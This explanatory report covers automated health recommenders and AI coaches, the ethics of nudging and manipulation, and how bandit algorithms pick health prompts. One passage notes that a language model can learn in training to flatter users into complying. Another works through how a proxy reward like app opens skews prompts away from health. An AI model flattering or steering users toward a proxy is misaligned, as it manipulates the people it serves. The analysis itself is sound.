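# Automated health and wellbeing suggestions: how they steer users, how users come to defer, and who checks them

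## What automated health suggestions are and how they reach a user

Automated health suggestions are advice about sleep, food, exercise or medical care that software picks for one person, using data about that person. They appear as a notification on a watch, a card in a phone app or a reply from a chatbot. Researchers call the software a *health recommender system*, after the recommender systems that shops and streaming services use to choose products and films. *Health Recommender Systems* (De Croon et al., 2021) reviewed 73 studies of such systems for laypeople and sorted the recommendations into four groups: lifestyle, nutrition, general health information and specific health conditions. Hospitals have related software that makes recommendations to doctors and nurses, but a health recommender system usually gives its suggestions directly to the user, with no trained person in between.

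An *AI health coach* is a system that gives health suggestions in conversation. It usually runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write fluent replies from huge amounts of text.

### From sensor to suggestion

Suppose a phone shows its owner the message "Go to bed 40 minutes earlier tonight". Current products use steps like the ones behind this message.

An automated health suggestion starts with sensor readings. A watch records the wearer's movement and measures their pulse by shining light into the skin. In the press release for its latest watches, Apple (2026) promises a heart rate reading every five seconds and a heart rate variability reading (the variation in the time between beats) as often as every five minutes.

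Software infers sleep from long stillness and changes in the pulse, since the sensors don't measure sleep directly. It estimates when the owner dozed off and woke, divides the night into stages, and often reduces the result to a score. These estimates can be wrong even if the sensors work perfectly. Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice* (2026) reported that new machine learning models had raised the accuracy of Google's sleep stages by 15%. If accuracy means the share of sleep that the software labels correctly, the older models must have mislabelled at least an eighth of it. Apple's new readiness score, a daily rating from 0 to 10 of the body's capacity for the day, combines recent activity, vital signs and the sleep score, so a wrong estimate of last night's sleep can affect advice about today's training.

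Suppose the software concludes that the phone's owner has averaged 6 hours 20 minutes of sleep over five nights, against a goal of seven hours. The candidate responses might include suggesting an earlier bedtime, a lighter workout tomorrow, or no coffee after lunch, as well as sending no message. The list of candidates can be long or short. Apple's readiness score, for example, comes with one of four recommendations, which range from "Recover" to "Go For It".

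The system then selects a candidate suggestion, the step at which systems differ most. Google says in its launch announcement for Health Coach that the coach bases each day's suggestions on readiness, progress toward the week's targets and the weather.

Once a suggestion has been chosen, it has to be put into words. "Go to bed 40 minutes earlier tonight" and "You are 3 hours 20 minutes short of sleep this week" rest on the same data but may well have different effects. Some designs also give reasons. Tom's Guide's *Apple's revamped Health app is live with iOS 27.2 public beta* reports that the test version of the app shows a rating such as "Needs Attention" above an explanation of the rating and a single step to improve it, such as a short walk.

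The owner may then go to bed early, swipe the message away or never see it. The watch will record the bedtime but not the reason for it, so a person who went to bed early with a cold looks the same in the data as a person who took the advice. Tonight's bedtime also doesn't show whether the owner will be healthier in a year. The last step, the update, therefore usually relies on a *proxy measure*, which is something easy to record, such as a bedtime or a tap on the screen, that stands in for the health outcome that matters. In a simple system, the update means only that tomorrow's suggestion uses tomorrow's data. In other systems, it changes how suggestions are selected. Users of Google's coach can also make changes themselves by revising their goals or personal details in conversation.

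### Four ways of selecting

The simplest method is a fixed rule. For instance, a developer may write a rule that applies when a user's average sleep over five nights falls more than 30 minutes short of their goal, and suggests going to bed earlier by the amount of the shortfall. De Croon calls such methods knowledge-based because the software uses explicit knowledge about the items and the user. A sleep doctor can read such a rule and object to it. But the rule applies to everyone who meets its condition, including people the developer didn't consider, such as a nurse who works night shifts.

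Another method is matching, which is familiar from online shops. Collaborative filtering compares the actions of many people, so someone whose records resemble those of users who took up an earlier bedtime gets the same suggestion. Content-based filtering looks for items similar to those the user already liked, so a user who finished one breathing exercise gets another. Both techniques track what people choose, which is good enough for a bookshop, but in health the suggestions people like may not be the ones that help them.

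Other systems learn from the user's responses. The software tries messages with different timing or content, records what the user does after each, and sends more of the kinds that improved the proxy measure. If the user ignores bedtime messages at ten o'clock but acts on them at eight, the software starts sending them at eight. An *adaptive suggestion* is one whose timing or content depends on the user's current state and past responses.

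Language-model coaches don't need a list of candidate suggestions. The model receives the user's data and the conversation so far, then selects and words a suggestion in a single step. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a typical example: a recommendation to take a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner, based on the user's recent activity and a missed workout. No one needs to have written that suggestion in advance. This fits poorly with an older definition, which De Croon takes from the researchers Wiesner and Pfeifer, that limits the items a health recommender system can recommend to "scientifically proven or at least generally accepted" medical information. A developer can vet a list of accepted items once, but without such a list, the developer has to test the model's replies on sample cases.

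De Croon found that most of the systems in the review mixed these methods. An automated coach could, for example, compute its sleep score with a fixed formula and use a language model to phrase the message. It can be hard to tell from the outside which methods a system uses. Forberger, Reisch and colleagues, in *Mapping Digital Nudges and Recommender Systems for Obesity Prevention* (2026), found that 31 of 68 research articles (46%) didn't describe how the system retrieved the items it recommended. Companies can also leave out such details. Apple's announcement names the study that supplied the data for its readiness score and mentions the exercise scientists and physicians who worked on the score, but doesn't give the formula.

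### What is on the market in late 2026

Google Health Coach left its public preview on May 19, 2026. More than 500,000 users gave feedback during the preview, according to Google (2026). The coach runs on Gemini, Google's language model, and comes with a subscription for $9.99 a month or $99 a year. A new user starts with a conversation about goals, daily routine, equipment and injuries. After that, the coach can use data on fitness, sleep, nutrition and menstrual cycle, along with location, local weather and, in the United States, medical records that the user chooses to share. It sets weekly targets and sends daily suggestions without being asked, and users can ask it questions at any time. At launch it worked only with Google's Fitbit and Pixel Watch devices.

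In Apple's version, the readiness score is a feature of two new watches, the Series 12 and the Ultra 4, and the rest is in a redesigned Health app for the iPhone and iPad. Apple announced the app on September 9, 2026, and was still testing it at the start of December. It included the app in a beta (a pre-release test version) of iOS 27.2, removed it before the public release, and restored it in the iOS 27.3 beta, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Back Apple's Redesigned Health App* (2026). The Dutch site iPhoned expects the finished version in mid-December (*iOS 27.3 bèta 3 is uit voor de iPhone*, 2026).

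The app summarises a user's data through the day and adds recommendations. In Apple's example, it suggests improving the user's wind-down routine after a stretch of late nights. A second tab shows a "Health Age", which compares measurements such as resting heart rate and sleep with the user's actual age. Apple also plans to sell laboratory tests, at $119 for more than 50 biomarkers, through the same app that comments on a user's metabolic health.

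OpenAI began with a separate health area inside ChatGPT, where a limited group of users could connect medical records and wellness apps, as *Introducing ChatGPT Health* explained. More than 70% of those users' health conversations took place outside that area. The version that OpenAI began rolling out to US adults on free and paid plans on July 23, 2026 can therefore use connected records and Apple Health data in any conversation. As a result, health advice can now appear in a chat about restaurants or weekend plans. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission each time, but users can turn the prompts off.

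WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, and Oura, which makes a ring, were in this market before Apple. According to Engadget's *Apple's redesigned Health app is available now* (2026), both collect much the same data as Apple and use AI and their own software to turn it into scores, summaries and recommendations.

### How many people use them

The best figures are for chatbots in the United States. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March for its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. It found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used an internet search engine (68%). A second poll, published in June (KFF, 2026), found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

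The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found similar results using different questions. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's independent poll found 16% for that last use, and the agreement is reassuring. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week.

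Among people in Pew's survey who get health information from chatbots, 47% called it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. These ratings reflect users' impressions, and few users will have had an independent way to check whether an answer was right.

Wearable owners differ somewhat from people who use chatbots for health. *More Americans own wearables, connected health devices* (Olsen, 2026) describes a Rock Health survey in which ownership was rising but owners were typically healthier and wealthier than other people. Chatbot health users also lean toward higher incomes in Pew's data. But KFF found that about a third of users with household incomes below $40,000 gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI. These people may be using the chatbot in place of a doctor, while someone who subscribes to a $99-a-year coach probably has a doctor.

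### Trust, reliance and the people who could check

These polls measure how many people ask, but provide much less information about who acts on the answers, or why. This report uses *trust* to mean a user's expectation that the system's suggestions are good and meant for the user's benefit. *Reliance* means acting on a suggestion, whatever the user believes about the system. It includes both users who think the advice over and agree with it and users who simply defer to it.

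A person can rely on a health suggestion without trusting it. Someone with a sore knee and no insurance might suspect that a chatbot is guessing, but still rest the knee for a week as it suggested because no better advice is within reach. Such cases are plausible, since in a KFF poll 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, and about three in ten had used it without that level of trust. It is just as ordinary to trust a suggestion and not follow it. A runner may fully believe a watch's low readiness score and still start a race after months of training for it. In the same poll, 18% of adults who had not sought physical health advice from AI in the past year trusted it for health information. The gap between 69% and 18% could mean that using AI builds trust or that people who already trust it are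 more likely to use it, and one poll is not enough to tell which.

Whether a user benefits from relying on a suggestion depends on how good it is, and several parties could check that. The user can check first, though following a suggested bedtime for one night is a poor test of it. The developer can check before release. Google consulted a panel of medical experts, and OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians who write test scenarios and define what a good answer must contain. Neither company's announcement describes anyone reading individual suggestions before they reach users.

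A clinician could do that, but only if the user brings the suggestion along. In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health saw a mental health professional. The public would like more human review than this. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans largely do not want AI in healthcare to operate without human oversight, and that 60% are uncomfortable with using it for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment.

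The remaining checks happen further from the user. Outside testers, such as university researchers, can test a product on prepared cases and publish its errors. A regulator can require evidence before a product goes on sale, or decide that the product carries too little risk to need it. Courts usually get involved last, after someone has acted on a bad suggestion and been harmed.

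## Nudges, and how they differ from advice, incentives and manipulation

An app that tells its user to sleep more is giving advice. It can also set a bedtime alarm that rings unless the user turns it off, or show last night's sleep score in red. The alarm and the colour are closer to what the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called a *nudge* in their 2008 book of that name.

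Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, quote the book's definition in full. A nudge is "any aspect of the choice architecture that alters people's behavior in a predictable way", as long as it works "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". *Choice architecture* means the setting in which people choose, including the order of a list, the wording of a question, and what happens if they do nothing. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because a ban removes an option.

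Here, a *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts choices without removing options or materially changing their costs. This definition doesn't require a nudge to do any good. Other descriptions include a beneficial aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), for instance, describes nudges as subtle influences that aim to get people to make better choices. The neutral definition is more useful for commercial products because a company can use the same techniques to sell subscriptions.

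### What separates a nudge from its neighbours

Information changes what a person knows, as when an app reports "You slept 6 hours 20 minutes". Reasoned advice adds grounds that the user can weigh and reject, such as a race on Sunday and five nights in a row of missed sleep goals. Sunstein later blurred the line between nudges and these two by counting reminders, warnings and disclosures as "educative" nudges. Non-educative nudges are easier to tell apart from advice because, according to Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) in *Nudging and Boosting*, they work through features that people typically say they don't care about, such as an item's position in a list or the choice between two equivalent wordings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that more patients agree to an operation when the surgeon speaks of 90% survival rather than 10% mortality, though few patients would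 give the phrasing as their reason for having surgery.

An incentive changes what an option costs or pays. A mandate takes options away or punishes people for choosing them. A phone lock that starts at eleven at night and can't be lifted before morning is a mandate, even if the message on the screen is worded kindly.

A *boost* builds a person's ability to decide. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff define boosts as interventions that target competences rather than immediate behaviour. A short lesson in reading a month of sleep data, so that the user can tell one bad night from a trend, would be a boost. A boost needs the user's cooperation, so its purpose must be clear to them. One way to tell a boost from a nudge is to remove the intervention. Behaviour should drift back when a nudge stops, while the effect of a successful long-term boost should last. If users' sleep is as bad a month after they cancel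 an app as it was before they started, the app was probably nudging them.

Philosophers disagree about *manipulation*. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes the predominant scheme in bioethics, which divides influence into rational persuasion, coercion, and manipulation, which covers everything in between. This scheme makes almost every non-educative nudge manipulative by definition, a conclusion that should require an argument.

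*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation more narrowly, as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. Influence is covert when the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison, since people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them.

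The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In a 1996 paper, Noggle described it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for instance through a false belief, undeserved guilt or attention to the wrong thing. A 2025 version extends the idea to pressure, because it holds that manipulation induces a mistake and that giving in against one's own better judgement counts as one.

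On both accounts, only some nudges are manipulative. Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because they help people to reflect. They call placing fruit at eye level in the cafeteria "plausibly manipulative", because it works outside people's awareness and uses a bias, but add that its benefits may still justify it.

### Six hard cases

A sleep app that sets an alarm for 10.30 pm when the user installs it is using a default. The default works through inertia, and the user can move or delete the alarm. But if the off switch is four menus deep, the alarm is no longer easy to avoid and becomes what Thaler and Sunstein call *sludge*, friction that keeps people from their goals. UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that takes subscriptions with one click but accepts cancellations only by phone, during limited hours. Users might instead set the alarm themselves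 because they know they lose track of time in the evening. Herzog and Hertwig call this self-nudging and class it as a boost.

A streak is harder to classify. Suppose a fitness app counts consecutive days of exercise and resets the count to zero after one missed day. The app removes no options and neither charges nor pays the user, so the streak looks like a nudge by the 2008 definition. But the developer has created something that users care about losing. Missing a day matters little on day 2, but by day 60 the prospect of losing the streak may send someone out running with a fever. The user can see the streak, so it isn't manipulation in Susser and colleagues' sense. It does fit the view of manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. It also fits Noggle's later account if the feverish user knows that they should rest and runs anyway.

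A red readiness score combines a number, which is information, with a colour that makes the number hard to ignore. Noggle's *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) counts such a nudge as manipulative if it makes a fact stand out more than its relevance to the decision warrants, but not if it merely highlights something true and important. So nobody can tell from the screen alone whether a red "3 out of 10" is manipulative. That depends on how well the score predicts a bad workout or an injury, and a score based on mislabelled sleep may predict little. It also depends on what the user plans to do, since the same red could be fair before a marathon but out of proportion before a walk to the shops.

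Suppose a chatbot opens with "You've done brilliantly this week" and then recommends less wine. The praise is no reason to drink less, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists charming someone into wanting to please as a manipulative tactic. But accurate praise also tells users something about their progress, and many human coaches use it. It becomes a hidden influence if the developer kept it because praised users comply more often and the users don't know that. Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if it is intended, but a language model can learn to flatter in training without anyone having planned it. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account, which the encyclopedia also covers, requires only negligence, meaning that the manipulator disregards whether the method shows the person any reasons. On that account, a developer who noticed the flattery and released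 the product anyway could be manipulating users.

An insurer's discount for walking 8,000 steps a day is an open incentive. It could be a nudge only if the sum were too small to count as "significantly changing" anyone's incentives, and whether $5 a month is that small depends on the customer. The insurer can still add a nudge by choosing whether to describe the price difference as a discount for walkers or a surcharge for everyone else.

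The clearest failure is an app that recommends a supplement because the seller has paid it to. If the app hides the payment, users will falsely believe the software picked the product for their health, and Susser and colleagues count planting false beliefs as one form of manipulation. Tiribelli and Calvaresi (2024), in *Rethinking Health Recommender Systems for Active Aging*, worry about systems that favour one brand of over-the-counter drug over cheaper ones, and argue that commercial interests in this field should bring duties of disclosure. A label such as "paid placement" would turn the suggestion into an ordinary advertisement, though its position at the top of the list would still be a nudge. Sunstein, who supports nudging, writes in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that the ethical objections to manipulation grow stronger as the manipulator's motives become more self-interested.

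### The argument that health nudges respect autonomy

*Autonomy* is a person's capacity to run their own life by reasons and values that they accept as their own. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging as *libertarian paternalism*, which tries to improve people's choices while leaving them free to choose. Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, a set of course notes, quotes the two halves of the idea. Choices should not be "blocked, fenced off, or significantly burdened", and the influence should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". For health products, the argument goes like this:

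1. Health nudges leave every option open and are easy to resist.
2. Some presentation is unavoidable, so a designer may as well choose a helpful one.
3. Health nudges point towards goals that the user endorses.

Therefore, health nudges are permissible.

Nys and Engelen (2017), in *Judging Nudging*, similarly argue that nudges towards people's own health need not be manipulative, and that some are justified even when they are. The argument works well for cafeterias, where the layout of the food is fixed, but less well for software that learns and can change its nudges.

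### Resisting software that learns from refusals

Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, compares a speed hump with the directions in Google Maps. Drivers can ignore both, but the hump is the same for everyone, including ambulances, while the app responds to a missed turn with new directions based on the car's position and live traffic. Yeung uses the term *hypernudge* for nudging that software personalises and continually updates, through algorithms that users can't inspect. The feedback works in three ways. A person's own behaviour changes what they see next, the company receives data that it can store and use for something else, and trends across all users change what each person sees.

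Health nudges can be harder to resist when software adapts them after each refusal. A user can easily swipe away a bedtime reminder at ten, but the software records the swipe and uses it to choose the next reminder. It might send one at eight, then use gentler wording, then mention tomorrow's run. Every option stays open each evening, but the user may not notice that the reminders are connected, which makes it hard to resist them deliberately as a series.

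Susser and colleagues add that digital records can expose weaknesses particular to one person. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which said the company could tell when young users felt "stressed" or "anxious". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at teenagers. A watch that logs poor sleep, a raised pulse and missed workouts could support similar guesses about its wearer.

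Yeung's argument is open to reasonable objections. Personalisation also makes suggestions fit better. A bedtime message that adapts to a nurse's night shifts serves her better than a fixed rule. Users can also silence an app or take off a watch, whereas a driver can't turn off a speed hump. Yeung's claim that hypernudges are extremely powerful rests on argument and examples, and only trials can show how much adaptive messages change health behaviour.

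Appealing to the user's consent is less convincing. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year, and notes that companies often ask for consent to future uses of data that nobody could have foreseen. Yeung also points out that a user who clicks "I agree" to let a company process their data has not thereby agreed to let it deceive them.

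Openness at the moment of choice might do better. Yeung imagines a cafeteria manager who puts up a sign at the entrance explaining that the healthier dishes are displayed prominently so that customers will be more likely to choose them. The sign removes the secrecy, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere. Yeung expects it to weaken the nudge too, and quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark that such techniques "work best in the dark". A health app could add a similar explanation under each message, such as "Sent at 8 pm because you usually act on messages at this time." Users might still go to bed earlier, in which case the explanation would not have weakened the nudge. If they stopped, the nudge had depended on their ignorance, which would undermine the claim that it was easy to resist.

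### No one has to send a notification

The claim that some presentation is unavoidable is true of much design. A doctor who reports the odds of an operation has to mention either survival or death first. An app that lists five workouts has to put one of them at the top.

The fact that options must be arranged somehow doesn't make every deliberate arrangement acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Defenders of nudging can reasonably answer that Jones meant harm, whereas a designer who puts the gentlest workout first may mean well. But they are then justifying the arrangement by its purpose, and have given up their original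 defence that some arrangement was inevitable.

The argument that nudges are unavoidable applies to layout and wording, but not to most of what makes health apps feel pushy. A cafeteria has to put its food somewhere, but an app doesn't have to send notifications or give out streaks, badges and compliments. Even a default alarm is avoidable, because the app could ask new users to choose a bedtime and leave the box empty until they do.

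The philosopher Marcia Baron, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, sees manipulativeness as a vice of excess and holding back potentially helpful advice as the opposite vice. Someone who pays for a sleep coach could reasonably complain if the coach sent nothing after five bad nights. But the complaint depends on the user having asked for help. A notification therefore needs the user's endorsement to justify it, which makes the claim about goals much more important.

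### Agreeing to "better sleep"

People who install a sleep app have usually agreed to something like "better sleep". They may not have agreed to a seven-hour target, a 10.30 pm bedtime or a nightly score, and they are even less likely to have agreed to whatever proxy measure the software is designed to raise. A parent may want better sleep but still refuse to give up an hour alone after the children are in bed.

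*Early Explorations of Recommender Systems for Physical Activity and Well-being* (Said, 2025) gives two hypothetical examples of how a system's goals can differ from its user's. Carl is recovering from a knee injury, and his physiotherapist wants him to do low-resistance training indoors. His wearable has learned that he likes long rides and keeps recommending hills. He can't correct it, so he ignores it. Maria, a runner, is exhausted after a hard week, but her watch recommends an interval session based on her heart rate variability. She takes this as a sign that she should push harder, strains a muscle and can't run for two weeks. Carl's case is a design fault, which products such as Google's coach partly fix by letting users revise their goals in conversation. Maria's is more awkward because the suggestion served a goal she endorsed, getting fitter, and following it still hurt her.

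A doctor who steers patients for their own good is acting paternalistically. In *AI paternalism*, software does the steering. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that people should be "better off, as judged by themselves," but AI paternalism implicitly replaces users' own judgment with the software's estimate, based on their data, of what is good for them.

Tiribelli and Calvaresi examine health recommender systems for older people and divide autonomy into three parts. *Competence* is the ability to understand information and act on it. A system can weaken competence by exploiting biases, or by taking over so many decisions that the user loses the skill. *Authenticity* means that people have reflected on the values behind their choices and accept them as their own. *Relatedness* covers the recognition and support from others that give someone the confidence to act. A strict diet plan can be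 medically correct and still damage relatedness if it keeps an older person away from shared meals.

Authenticity is the biggest problem for the argument about endorsed goals. Tiribelli and Calvaresi point out that people may adapt their preferences to the options a recommender system shows them. A user who endorses the 10.30 bedtime after six months of reminders may have come to value early nights or may have stopped imagining an alternative, and their endorsement looks the same either way. One reply is that good teachers and coaches change people's tastes too, and nobody thinks less of a love of running because a coach inspired it. That seems right as long as the person would accept how the change came about once they knew.

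Tiribelli and Calvaresi recommend that systems give users a private space to say how they want to live, and that companies not use what users write there to sell them things. When a preference conflicts with a health goal, they want the system to explain the conflict in terms the user can understand. They also complained in 2024 that users couldn't ask why a system had made a recommendation. Language-model coaches now readily answer such questions, but a fluent answer may not describe how the software chose the suggestion.

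Much of this work is still theoretical. In *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications*, Calvaresi, Carli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 92 studies of persuasive software in health and found that 60% had gone no further than a concept. They also judged that consent and the potential for manipulation had received too little study. Forberger and colleagues reviewed 68 articles on obesity prevention and found only two that dealt with recommender systems and digital nudges together.

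The field also tends to separate persuasion from manipulation in a way that doesn't work, because an app can keep every option on the screen and still manipulate its users. Tiribelli and Calvaresi, like Calvaresi and colleagues, treat persuasion as legitimate on the grounds that, unlike manipulation, it leaves people's alternatives in place. But as the philosopher Joseph Raz put it, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, manipulation doesn't interfere with a person's options. Instead, it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

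Making the user healthier doesn't settle the matter either, because most people think manipulation can wrong someone even when it benefits them. Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* identifies one possible reason. Nudges trigger a disposition to decide by a particular mental shortcut, and the worry is that this undermines a person's ability to reason well at that moment. The worry is weakest when users have arranged the shortcut for themselves, such as by setting an evening alarm, because they did their reasoning in advance.

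### When the argument holds

The argument holds for some health nudges. The most important condition is that users choose the specific target as well as the general goal, and can change both. Turning the nudge off should take no more effort than following it, and the software should accept a refusal. After two or three ignored reminders, it can ask whether the user still wants them, but it shouldn't just try another way to persuade them. Colours, scores and warnings should be no more alarming than the evidence warrants. If someone pays to influence a suggestion, the software should name them next to it on the screen.

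A nudge should also remain acceptable to users once it is explained to them. Dowding and Oprea (2024) propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. For health apps, a rough version is to ask whether users would still want a message if they were told the true reasons for its timing and wording.

An alarm that users set for themselves meets these conditions easily. A streak can meet them if rest days don't break it. The undisclosed supplement deal doesn't meet them, even if the supplement helps. The adaptive bedtime message may or may not meet them, and users can't easily find out. They can see its goal and how to turn it off, but usually only the developer can see which other messages the software tried first and why it settled on this one.

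## How adaptive systems choose suggestions and how much they change behaviour

Users of a commercial app can't see how it chooses its messages, but researchers who build similar software publish their designs. They call software that sends adaptive suggestions a *just-in-time adaptive intervention*. According to *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, it aims to give people the right type and amount of support at the right time. Trials of these systems also measure how much they change behaviour, which helps test Yeung's claim that adaptive nudges are extremely powerful.

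### The parts of an adaptive system

A developer starts from a *distal outcome*, the long-term health result that matters, and picks a *proximal outcome*, a short-term change that should lead to it. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, by Qian, Walton and colleagues, describes the other components. *Decision points* are the times at which the software may act. At each one, it checks the user's state, such as their location, the weather or their steps so far that day, and a *decision rule* determines which option it chooses for that state. The options normally include sending nothing.

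*Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes an app for people giving up smoking, with a decision point every two hours while the user is awake. The state is the user's self-reported stress. The app can suggest an easy coping strategy, a more demanding one, or nothing. The proximal outcome is whether the user tried a coping strategy in the past hour, and the distal outcome is seven days in a row without smoking by week 12.

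A developer can write the decision rule by hand, or the software can learn it from users' responses by *reinforcement learning*, which favours actions that earn more *reward*. The reward is a number the program calculates after each action, usually from the proximal outcome. Many health apps use a simple form of reinforcement learning called a *bandit*, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to decide how long to keep testing them all before settling on the one that seems to pay best, and an app with several possible messages has the same problem.

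### Noon or evening

Suppose a walking app can send one prompt a day, at noon or in the evening. The reward is 1 if the user walks within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise. So far, the user has walked after 6 of 10 noon prompts and 3 of 10 evening prompts.

Ten tries is very little evidence for sending only noon prompts from now on. An evening prompt that works half the time in the long run would still produce three or fewer walks in ten tries about one time in six. If the app stopped sending evening prompts now, it would collect no more data on how well they work.

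*Thompson sampling* deals with this by sending each prompt as often as it is likely to be the better one, given the results so far. The software stores what it has learned about each prompt's success rate as a probability distribution. It starts from a uniform distribution, written Beta(1,1), which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each walk then adds one to the first number, and each ignored prompt adds one to the second. After ten tries of each:

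- Noon is at Beta(1+6, 1+4) = Beta(7,5), with a mean of 7/12, or 0.58.
- Evening is at Beta(1+3, 1+7) = Beta(4,8), with a mean of 4/12, or 0.33.

At the next decision point, the software draws a random number from each distribution and sends the prompt with the higher draw. If it draws 0.61 for noon and 0.29 for evening, it sends the noon prompt. Because the two distributions overlap, the evening draw is higher on about one day in ten, and the software sends the evening prompt instead.

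If the user walks after the next evening prompt, evening moves to Beta(5,8) and its share of future prompts rises from 10% to 15%. If the user ignores it, evening moves to Beta(4,9) and its share drops to 7%. After 100 tries of each prompt at the same success rates, the app would choose evening for fewer than one prompt in 10,000. That is efficient if the user's habits stay the same. But if the user changes jobs and can now walk only after dinner, the app would take a long time to switch to evening prompts, unless the developer makes it discount old data.

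*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google trial in which software chose each day among 12 actions: six message themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, each sent in the morning or the afternoon. The software's information about each user included age, survey answers, steps over the past week and reactions to earlier messages. Using this information makes it a *contextual bandit*, which can learn that different messages suit different people and days. PEARL explored more crudely than Thompson sampling does. It took the action with the best predicted result 70% or 80% of the time and otherwise picked at random from all 12, so its random picks were as likely to be unpromising messages as promising ones.

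### What happens when the reward changes

Suppose the developer of the walking app changes the reward from "walked within 30 minutes" to "opened the app", while the user and the prompts stay the same. At noon this user tends to glance at the message and go out, while in the evening they are on the sofa holding their phone. They opened the app after 4 of the 10 noon prompts and 8 of the 10 evening prompts.

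| Reward | Noon prompt | Evening prompt | Share sent in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walked within 30 minutes | 6 of 10, Beta(7,5) | 3 of 10, Beta(4,8) | about 10% |
| Opened the app | 4 of 10, Beta(5,7) | 8 of 10, Beta(9,3) | about 96% |

The software now sends nearly all its prompts in the evening, when they produce half as many walks, because that timing maximises the measure the developer chose. The user sees only a reminder to go for a walk.

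Data from real users suggest that app use and health behaviour can differ widely. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) reports that one participant wore their Fitbit 88% of the time but viewed the app's pages on only 3% of occasions. Another wore it 30% of the time and viewed pages on 33% of occasions. Software rewarded for page views would class the first person as unresponsive, however much they walked.

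Developers can't avoid proxy measures, since a blood test after six months gives one result for some 180 daily messages and can't show which of them helped. But some proxies are better than others. A count of steps in the half hour after a prompt credits the prompt with a walk that the user would have taken an hour later anyway. PEARL's reward reduces that problem by comparing steps over the 24 hours after each message with the user's usual steps. Doherty, Lambe and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of the Effect of App-Based Exercise Prescription Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested software whose short-term outcome was the user's satisfaction after each exercise session. Such software could do well by prescribing pleasantly easy sessions, so the study sensibly measured exercise intensity too. Habets and Coninx, in *A Goal-Based Approach for Persuasive Health-Behaviour Recommender Systems*,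 complain that research on persuasive recommendations mostly measures whether people are willing to accept a suggestion and neglects long-term changes in behaviour.

Companies also have commercial reasons to choose a proxy. Those that sell subscriptions earn money when users renew, those that sell advertising earn it when users look at the screen, and insurers gain when claims fall or healthy customers stay. These aims often fit with better health, since people who feel fitter may well renew. They conflict most clearly when a user has formed a solid exercise habit and no longer needs the app, which is good for the user's health but loses the company a subscription.

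The documented cases mostly show that such rewards are possible, and don't show a company putting them ahead of its users' health. SARA, a project that Qian and colleagues describe, sent adaptive messages to adolescents and young adults at risk of substance abuse to encourage them to keep supplying data. That was a legitimate research aim, but the same method would work for a company that wanted more screen time. Workplace wellness programmes, which resemble many insurers' schemes, sometimes pay for steps directly. In one 12-month trial modelled partly on them, 386 inactive adults could earn up to $50 for reaching daily step goals. Under a programme like that, someone who swims regularly may earn nothing. In PEARL, Google based the reward on steps and used app activity only to describe the user's state. Outsiders know this because Google published the trial, and they would need the same information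 to judge a product on sale.

### Randomising every prompt

An ordinary randomised trial assigns each person to a group once, whereas a *micro-randomised trial* randomises the same person at every decision point, often hundreds of times. For example, chance might decide that someone gets a prompt at noon on Tuesday but not at noon on Thursday. A consistent difference in behaviour between noons with a prompt and noons without one must then come from the prompt.

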